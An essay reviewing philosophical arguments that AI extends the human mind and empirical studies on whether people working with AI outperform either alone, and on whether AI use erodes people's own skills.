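One way to avoid this is to apply the conditions to one subject at a time. Clark and Chalmers allowed that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about favourite dishes but none of the customer's other beliefs. Similarly, a writer could accept an assistant's spelling without checking it but check every date it gives her. The assistant might then extend her knowledge of spelling but not of history.

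Their Scrabble example suggests another way. A player shuffles her letter tiles until a word occurs to her, and Clark and Chalmers count the shuffling as part of her thought, although she rejects most of the arrangements. They required endorsement in Otto's case because the sentences in his notebook had to serve as beliefs. Someone who asks an assistant for ten openings to a speech and rejects nine is more like the Scrabble player. Clark later required endorsement of anything that becomes part of a person's cognitive system, so he may not accept this, but it seems the better reading of the original examples. The comparison is imperfect because the assistant writes the openings, while the Scrabble player has to think of the words herself.

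In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that engineers should model AI as part of the user's self, and that safety depends on designing the person and the system to regulate each other, not on constraining the system from outside. One measure they suggest for how closely the two are coupled is mutual information, or how much an observer can learn about one party's decisions from the other's. But an office manager and an obedient clerk would score highly even though they are two people. A high score would therefore be evidence of influence, but it wouldn't show that the AI is part of the user's self.

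### Digital Andy

Clark has since helped apply his theory to language models themselves. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about the extended mind. They used retrieval-augmented generation rather than retraining the model on Clark's works. Software looks for relevant passages in an outside store of text and passes them to the model, which draws on them in its answer. The store does for the model roughly what the notebook does for Otto. Replacing a passage in it could change the model's answers without altering the numbers inside the model, much as Otto's twin believes the museum is on 51st Street because that address is in his notebook.

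The paper uses this to ask whether Digital Andy is itself an extended cognitive system, or at least an extended computational one. The question bears on the view that AI merely extends people, because here the notebook extends the model. If the arrangement counts as extended cognition, a language model has cognition of its own to extend. If it counts only as extended computation, something close to the conditions of availability, access and endorsement can be met without a mind. We would then have to decide that there is a mind before we could use those conditions to determine where it stops.

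### Text that enters a person's intentions

Otto's notebook holds only what he wrote in it, whereas a language model produces sentences that its user has never seen. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that existing theories of extended cognition don't cover this. Their opening example involves no computer. Someone at a conference is saying that she finds the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring, but she can't find the word for her criticism of his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and she uses it to finish her sentence. She already held the opinion, and she makes the word her own by accepting it.

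Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the equivalent with a machine "midtended cognition", meaning something between intending and extending. It happens when a system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally produces something, and she keeps some sense of being its author. When they gave ChatGPT the unfinished sentence about Deleuze, it suggested "dense and abstract for some readers". They think such a system could arrive at "abstruse" if it could draw on the speaker's papers and messages.

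They grade cases by width and depth. Width is how much of the person's work and history the system takes into account, from the last word she typed to everything she has ever written or read. Depth is how finely the system's contributions are mixed with hers, from whole texts, through paragraphs and sentences, to single words, letters and eventually nerve signals. On this account, a person who asks a chatbot for an email and receives a complete one is having a conversation with it, however well it imitates her. Midtended cognition requires the contributions to be mixed more finely, as when a code editor keeps suggesting the rest of the line a programmer is typing.

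Most chatbot use therefore does not extend the mind in this sense. Neither does using an AI agent that works alone for a day and returns a finished report. If people come to rely on agents for increasingly long tasks, they will move away from this kind of extension, even if they get much more done.

The weak point in the definition is its reliance on the sense of authorship. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge that people adopt suggestions for many reasons. A suggestion may be what the writer was about to say, or what she would have said after more reading. She may also accept it because she trusts the system, is lazy, or fears that her own version would be worse. She could feel like the author in any of these cases, so the feeling is poor evidence that the text expresses what she meant.

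They also describe a tennis racket that adjusts a player's movements as she swings. The game feels effortless to her. With an ordinary racket, that ease would be a sign that the racket was responding only to her, but this one anticipates her movements and corrects her stroke. Ease of use and automatic trust are good signs of extension only when the aid contributes nothing of its own. Clark and Chalmers asked in 1998 whether Otto would believe a new entry if someone had tampered with his notebook. They didn't answer, but they suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

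### Extending what language already contains

Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Harald Wiltsche, a philosopher at Linköping University in Sweden, make a different argument for the same claim in Microsoft Research's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* (2026). They draw on Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of how experience is structured.

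In *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, Archer and Wiltsche start their argument from perception. Someone walks round a red car. The shades and outlines she sees keep changing, but she sees a single car throughout. Then she notices a scratch, stops, and thinks of the car as a thing with properties: it is red, smooth and damaged. She has something to put into words only at this point, and the words express a structure that was already in her experience. Archer and Wiltsche hold that language contains a great many such structures, which they call sedimented, as if they had settled in layers. A language model learns the statistical relations among these structures from human writing and then extends them.

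This is extension in the sense that a suburb extends a city. It concerns where AI came from, and would be true of a system that nobody used. It would also be true of an agent that works without any person thinking alongside it, so it doesn't support the other half of the extension claim, that AI is not a separate agent. In *AI is Not Artificial*, Archer infers that AI is "not beyond our understanding or control" because it presupposes human intelligence, but this doesn't follow. People invented the rules of chess, yet a chess program can beat every human player with moves that people struggle to explain.

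Archer and Wiltsche argue that experience continually corrects what people believe, while a language model only continues patterns within text. They think this difference explains why models state falsehoods fluently, and why they handle familiar kinds of reasoning well but fail when they must combine concepts in new ways. They call this limit a "structural boundary", not merely an engineering problem, because they think only an understanding directed at the world can produce "genuinely new conceptual relations".

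Competition mathematics is a partial test, because the problems are new. Margondai and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached an officially certified gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. It worked in ordinary language and within the time limit for human contestants. A year earlier, two other DeepMind systems had reached silver-medal standard with 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language for them, and they needed days of computing.

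Solving an unfamiliar Olympiad problem usually means combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, so the gold-medal result is evidence against the claim that models always fail at this. It is weaker evidence that models can form new conceptual relations, because the problem setters already had solutions that used existing mathematics.

A theorem that nobody had proved before would be a harder test. Independent mathematicians would have to check the proof and decide whether the theorem was new.

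If a model's theorem passed both checks, the model would have connected concepts in a way that no human text had, so the boundary that Archer and Wiltsche describe couldn't lie where they seem to put it. They could reply that mathematics is sedimented thought, since they list it beside language, and that a proof only draws out what the axioms already contain. But most proofs by human mathematicians do the same, so the prediction would then rule out very little.

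A better defence would limit the prediction to new concepts. Carter and Nielsen's distinction suggests how to test that version. Mathematicians might find a new definition in a model's proof and begin to use it in their own problems. The model would then have produced a new concept that they could go on using without the model.

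## Do people with AI perform better than either alone?

Hernández-Orallo and Vold expected a translator working sentence by sentence with an AI system to do better than either could alone. Testing this requires scores for the translator alone, the system alone and the two together. If the pair outscores the translator, the system has augmented her. If the pair also outscores the system, the two show complementarity, because each must be supplying something the other lacks.

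Many studies only compare people using AI with people working alone. That is enough for a hospital whose doctors must by law make the final decision. But anyone who could use the system by itself also needs to know whether people with AI do better than the AI alone, and so does anyone who says that AI extends human thinking. If a person would have done better by handing in the system's answers unread, it is hard to see how the system has improved her thinking.

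### Ten overrides

Suppose an AI system checks 100 X-rays for fractures and gets 85 right. A doctor who would get 75 right on her own sees the system's answers and overrides 10 of them. Each answer is yes or no, so every override either corrects an error or introduces one. If she corrects five errors and introduces five, the score stays at 85, so the pair beats the system only if at least six of her overrides are corrections. With four corrections and six new errors, the pair scores 83, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the system.

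If she picked her 10 cases at random, the AI would be wrong in about 15 per cent of them. She would correct 1.5 errors on average, and the pair would score 78. That is still higher than her own 75, so a study that compared only the pair with the doctor would show a gain, even though her overrides made the result worse than the AI's alone. To improve on the AI, at least 60 per cent of her overrides must be in cases the AI got wrong, four times the rate she would get by chance.

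If a new version of the system is right 95 times, only five errors remain. If she still overrides 10 answers, the best she can do is correct all five errors and spoil five right answers, which leaves the score at 95. To improve on the system, she has to override fewer answers and choose them better. If she overrides five, at least three must be corrections. That is a success rate of 60 per cent, 12 times what she would get by choosing answers at random. She can manage that only if she has information about particular patients that the system lacks, such as where they feel pain.

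### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed 370 comparisons from these experiments as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

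People working with AI beat either alone by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. One team of researchers ran the same design on several tasks. On each of the two below, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

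Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding whether to trust her own answer or the system's when the two differ.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the averages mostly measure how well people decide when to override the AI. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. The baseline is whichever scored higher alone, the person or the AI. This makes it slightly too high, because when the two scores are close, the higher one is partly due to luck. That bias can't explain much of the loss where one partner was well ahead, as with the hotel reviews.

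Most of those AI systems classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis with generative AI only, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.35, so moving to language models has not so far produced complementarity on average.

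The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few of the experiments measured the AI alone. The results also vary widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so some of the models were old by the time the papers appeared. They themselves checked 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work and had a second AI agent check more, which is a light audit for a collection of this size.

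They also found better results when people and AI divided the work, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two. This fits the override example, since a doctor who takes only the cases she is better at never has to decide whether to overrule a stronger AI. But the studies weren't designed to test this, and those that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Doctors and forecasters

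Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on clinical diagnosis in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had a median score of 76 per cent. Doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. So there was little augmentation and no complementarity, though GPT-4 could have raised the doctors' scores a lot.

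Two other studies in the same review help explain this. In a radiology study, doctors gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own reading of the image. In a mammogram study, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI made wrong suggestions. Because doctors can trust AI either too little or too much, telling them all to trust it more, or less, would not solve the problem.

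By 2025, a system built from several models had diagnosed at least 80 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on which 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. Margondai and colleagues discount this comparison because the researchers had ties to Microsoft, the cases were unusually hard, and the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or ask colleagues. The comparison also didn't test doctors working with the system. Written cases remove one of a doctor's advantages, which is being able to examine the patient.

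Forecasting shows why that matters, because the value of a second forecast is easy to calculate. Suppose a shop manager and an AI system both forecast weekly sales, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. If the manager's typical error is h and the system's is a, the most accurate combination gives her forecast a weight of a²/(a² + h²). In the table, her typical error stays at 10 while the system's falls.

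| System's typical error | Weight on the manager's forecast | Error of the combined forecast | Improvement on the system alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7.1 | 29% |
| 5 | 20% | 4.5 | 11% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.0 | 2% |

The manager is as good a forecaster in the last row as in the first, but she has much less to add. She has even less to add if her errors resemble the system's. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight on her forecast is (a² − ρah)/(a² + h² − 2ρah), which reaches zero when ρ = a/h. When the system's typical error is 5, a correlation of 0.5 reduces her weight to zero. When it is 2, a correlation of 0.2 is enough. If she studies the same sales records as the system, the correlation will probably be higher than that. But if she has heard that the road outside will close next week, she can still improve the forecast, however good the system is with the records.

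Experiments with real forecasters have mostly tested augmentation. In a 2024 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 991 people answered six forecasting questions, and those with a strong language model were about a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions. One version of the strong model gave deliberately overconfident advice, and it also improved accuracy. As with the doctor's random overrides, a person can do better with AI than alone without judging its advice well.

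### What happened in chess

For years, chess was the favourite example of people and machines performing better together than either alone. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he helped to launch "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They used several computers and beat grandmasters who had chess engines of their own. Kasparov later wrote that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

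The amateurs beat grandmasters who understood chess at least as well as they did. They were good at getting the engines to examine the right positions and at deciding which engine to trust. No single engine could do this for itself, so the amateurs contributed to their team's play even though any of the engines would have beaten them.

Engines have since become so strong that they make few mistakes a person could find. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. This suggests that people add little, but it isn't conclusive, because good play on both sides may lead to a draw whether it comes from the person or the engine. Chess is also a game in which it is unusually hard for a person to help, because everything relevant is on the board and the person has no outside information to add, such as knowledge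 of a road closure.

### From more code to more software

Programmers have adopted AI faster than people in most other professions, and their tools record what they do. They usually propose changes in batches called pull requests, which a colleague can review before they become part of the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools with that of colleagues whose use hadn't changed. Their main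 estimate was that AI increased output by 46 per cent. They are more confident that output increased than they are about the amount, because the tools weren't assigned at random and some of their other methods gave much smaller figures.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, which is some evidence that quality didn't fall. But He and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

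Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, asked how much of the extra code written with AI reaches users. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similarly active developers from a year earlier. AI tools together raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) by 180 per cent, but projects per developer rose by 50 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased.

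Some of the shrinkage may come from what they counted. AI may write longer code for the same job, and a release may now contain more features than it used to. Demirer and colleagues put it down mainly to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. In their model, each stage combines what it receives from the stage before with effort of its own. Suppose AI multiplies the earlier stage's output by A and effort at the later stage stays the same. The later stage's output is then multiplied by

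(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ measures how easily more input from the earlier stage can replace effort at the later one, and θ is the percentage by which the later stage's output rises when that input rises by 1 per cent. They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, to take an illustrative figure, twice as much code produces 21 per cent more finished work. Ten times as much produces 26 per cent more, and no amount can produce more than that, because the reviewers' hours stay the same.

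A bottleneck of this kind does not show that people contribute something the system couldn't. Requiring a colleague to approve every change would create one even if she never caught an error. The company that He and colleagues studied relieved its bottleneck mostly by moving review to machines. If that works, output can rise further, but people then do less of the thinking, which makes it outsourcing rather than augmentation.

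### Novices in a biology laboratory

In laboratory work the last steps are physical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best language models then available from three companies.

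Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models got further through the intermediate steps. They were also more likely to grow cells successfully (69 per cent against 55), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The models often gave wrong answers when analysing genetic sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

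A language model can't handle a pipette, so the person was always the better of the two working alone. Any gain over the person alone would therefore have counted as both augmentation and complementarity. Pooled studies that require a score for the AI alone leave such tasks out, which probably makes complementarity look rarer than it is.

The result was different for tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The two studies used different tasks and probably different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of physical work. We also can't tell from the mid-2025 results how much newer models would help in a laboratory.

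### Choosing the problem and judging the result

People who expect humans to remain useful often argue that AI changes which part of the work they do. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from producing material to deciding when to use AI, how to frame the task and how to assess the output. Licklider proposed much the same role for people in 1960.

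Most of the experiments above can't test whether people are needed to choose the problem, because the researchers chose it. The score for the AI alone therefore also reflects the work of whoever wrote the question. The forecasting example suggests that people could continue to contribute by choosing the problem, because a person usually knows what she wants better than a system can predict it. That contribution would shrink if systems became good at predicting what people want, as Aristotle's anticipating shuttle would have to be.

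Some evidence suggests that framing a task well takes knowledge. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study of students using AI to correct faulty machine-learning programs. Those who already understood the problem asked specific questions and did better, while the others asked vague ones and followed the AI down unproductive paths. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that only experienced programmers became more productive with AI, although beginners used it for more of their code. But He and colleagues found similar gains at most levels of seniority, and Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which novice customer-support staff gained 30 per cent or more. Perhaps support staff need less skill at framing because customers bring them the problem.

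The app marketplaces are limited evidence of what happens when building software gets easier but choosing what to build does not. More people can now make an app, but the new apps have not increased total use. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. If they are poor, knowing what to build was the scarce skill.

The evidence on judging results is less encouraging, because people often don't do it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI received no explicit review before developers closed them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public code from organisations that work on AI, about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI had a human reviewer other than the author. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those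 with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for who had contributed them. Among developers the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

These records count only formal reviews by someone else, so they omit the judgement of a developer who reads an agent's code carefully before submitting it. They can also include approvals that involved no judgement. At the company He and colleagues studied, most of the reviewers' extra work consisted of approvals without comment.

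Even people who check the work may fail to tell good from bad, as the radiologists given false suggestions did. Those who can tell may lose the ability if they stop doing the work themselves. Margondai and colleagues suggest that organisations plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewers catch. If they also counted how often reviewers rejected correct work, they would have both numbers in the override example and could work out whether the reviewers were improving on the system.

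## What happens to people's own abilities?

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented writing and told King Thamus it would improve people's memory and make them wiser. Thamus replied that inventors are poor judges of what their inventions will do. He expected writing to make people forgetful, because they would rely on written marks and stop exercising their memories. He also thought they would read a great deal without being taught, and so would seem wise while knowing little.

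Socrates then added his own complaint that a text can't answer questions, so a reader who asks what it means gets only the same words again. A language model does answer, which may make the appearance of wisdom harder to see through. Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, argues that people can mistake the clarity of a chatbot's explanation for their own understanding. The paper has no new data, but it cites an experiment by Fisher, Goddu and Keil in which searching the internet led people to overrate what they knew without it.

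The usual reply to Thamus is that writing made new kinds of thinking possible. A reader can go back over a written argument, compare two statements made a year apart and see that they conflict, or follow a proof that is too long for anyone to keep in their head. Plato himself used writing to make the case against it, and Tankelevitch and colleagues name writing as an older tool that augmented thinking.

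Thamus and this reply can both be right, because he was predicting what people would remember without the text and the reply is about what they can do with it. Writing was still worth adopting, partly because pen and paper are cheap and seldom fail. Language models are less dependable, so people who rely on them may still need the ability they have stopped practicing.

### Measuring the loss

To test whether Thamus's prediction holds for AI, researchers would give people one unaided test before they get an AI system and another after they have used it for a while. They would give the same two tests to people who never had the system. The scores below are invented.

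| Invented scores, all without the aid | Users before | Users after | Others before | Others after | Users' change minus others' change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit ends with the aid | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Users learn less | 60 | 65 | 60 | 75 | −10 |
| Atrophy | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 | −10 |

In the top row, the aid worked as an extender and left its users no worse than before. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a similar result from Wiles and colleagues, who called the AI an "exoskeleton". Consultants with no technical training could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it.

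The other two rows end in the same figure, although only the people in the bottom row lost an ability they once had. A study that tested both groups only at the end would find a 10-point gap in either case. The distinction matters because much of the research on AI tests students and beginners, who are supposed to be improving, so it mostly measures learning that didn't happen rather than atrophy, though missed learning is also a real harm.

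### Two versions of a maths tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest classroom experiments, which took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The researchers assigned each of about fifty classes to one of three ways of practising maths, with 839 students in the main sample. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

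Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had a chatbot built on GPT-4, with brief instructions to tutor the student through the problem. The remaining classes had the same chatbot with much longer instructions, which included the correct solution, the mistakes teachers expected, and a rule to give hints but never the full solution. The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the following estimates, converted here to scores out of 100.

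| How the class practised | Practice score (aid allowed) | Exam score (no aid) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students who had used the plain chatbot did 17 per cent worse in the exam than those who had used only textbooks. Students who had used the version that gave hints did about as well as the textbook group, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice.

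When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Its errors of reasoning lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions, so they do not seem to have taught students bad methods. Its arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much as its errors of reasoning did. Bastani and colleagues concluded that most students were simply copying the answers. If that is right, a more accurate chatbot would have raised their practice scores without teaching them any more maths.

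Thamus's other prediction also held up. Students with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with the hint version thought it had improved their exam results when it hadn't. Such misjudgments are a reason for caution about surveys that rely on self-ratings. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* (Yan, Fang and Zou, 2026) found that, among 421 Chinese undergraduates, those who used AI more rated their own critical thinking more highly. These ratings can't show whether heavier users thought better or were just more confident.

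The maths experiment was limited to one subject in one school, and each exam came straight after the practice. Unlike the plain version, the hint version had the correct solutions as well as an instruction to withhold them, so we can't say how much the hints alone contributed. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, Dolan (2026) quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, as saying that they had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering". Better tutors may be possible. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those given maths help written by ChatGPT showed learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for those given no help.

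### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin studied adults learning something for work. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 per cent of the marks. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, a slightly wider gap. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

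The biggest difference was on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out their causes, while the typical programmer with AI ran into only one. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by dealing with those errors, which is plausible, but they didn't vary the number of errors to test it.

The session took about an hour, and nobody's job depended on knowing Trio. The programmers had no knowledge of it to lose, so the result belongs in the "users learn less" row of the table. In two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

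### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In one, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The AI group then lost the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

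Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose whom to count. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by asking the assistant, so the AI group probably kept more of its weakest members. Liu and colleagues pointed this out themselves and repeated the experiment with a short unaided test at the start. The gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

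This isn't atrophy either, since adults don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The AI group had less practice, and may also have been less willing to make an effort once they lost access to the AI, especially as their pay didn't depend on correct answers. A small loss of willingness could matter a great deal if it built up over years of use, but we can't tell from these experiments whether that happens.

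### People who already had the skill

Evidence of atrophy has to come from people who were good at something before they had AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software highlights possible adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

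This is the most worrying result in the section, because the doctors had each done thousands of examinations and a missed adenoma can be fatal. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. After it arrived, the patients examined without it may have been different, or the doctors may have been busier. Liu and colleagues class the evidence as correlational for this kind of reason. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention when working without the software, in which case a reminder might restore their performance. Hospitals could find out by regularly measuring unaided detection, both where doctors use the software and where they don't.

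A study of essay writing from the same year attracted far more publicity. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no aid, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

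Failing to remember a text that someone else largely wrote isn't surprising, and it doesn't show that a person has become worse at writing. In a fourth session, months later, people from the ChatGPT group wrote without it, which was the closest the study came to a removal test. Their brain activity was weaker than that of people who had written unaided all along. But only 18 of the 54 participants came back, and only nine of those switched from ChatGPT to no aid. The comparison group had also practiced writing unaided in three earlier sessions. The study is too small, and brain activity too indirect a measure of ability, to support the headlines about AI damaging people's brains.

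### A larger and longer record

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the largest study from that year, follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looks for a pattern in their practice records that it associates with AI use. A stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users who had reached the official rosters of elite contests. For newer users who reached the main university contest, a larger shift towards the pattern even went with better results where AI was forbidden.

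The paper's explanation is that elite contests select people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. If so, studying only successful competitors would make AI look harmless. The records can't show that AI caused any of these differences. Codeforces also doesn't enforce any ban on AI, so some of the measured skill may have been the AI's.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this kind of evidence is hard to get. Experiments can test what people have learned, but not across everyone who uses AI. Usage records cover far more people, but they show what people produce with the system, not what they could do without it. The paper doesn't claim that AI is known to be eroding learning on a large scale, and the studies above wouldn't support that claim.

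### Attempting, checking and accepting

The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the damage to people's abilities depends on how much of the thinking they still have to do. An AI system can require people to attempt a step themselves, let them check a step it has done, or let them accept its result without checking.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted them by how they used it.

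| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Took the code, then asked questions until it made sense | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
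| Had the AI find and fix the faults repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups are very small and the programmers chose their own methods, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, the four people in the lowest-scoring group were involved throughout and took longer than anyone else, but they left the checking to the AI. People who made the effort to type out the AI's code by hand learned no more than people who pasted it.

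The pattern was similar in the fractions experiment. People who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had started out level, but people had again chosen for themselves how to use the assistant. The Turkish experiment provides stronger evidence on this point because students were randomly assigned to the hint version.

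Tankelevitch and colleagues say better designs help people work forward to their own solution instead of backward from one the AI has produced. They cite research suggesting that this approach suits people who are new to a task or want to learn from it. It would only annoy someone who needs a letter translated quickly and doesn't want to learn the language.

Making such help available isn't enough, because many people will take the answer if they can get it. In the fractions experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. They may have done worse because they were weaker solvers to begin with, but the effect of cost on use is easy to believe.

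### Which skills are worth keeping

Some losses of skill hardly matter. Calculators have made most of us slower at long division, but few people would give them up to regain that speed. Tankelevitch and colleagues ask when people who seem lazy are sensibly putting their effort elsewhere. A programmer who no longer remembers the exact wording of commands may have used the time saved to get better at planning software. Most of the studies above would not detect that improvement, because they test only the skill that the AI took over.

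A lost skill matters when the person needs it to judge the system's work or to manage without the system. Someone may keep enough skill for the first but not the second. A bookkeeper who can no longer add up a long column may still notice that a total is ten times too large. That is enough while her software is running, but not if it fails on the day the accounts are due. Pilots need to be able to fly without autopilot because it can fail in flight. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots rely on it less.

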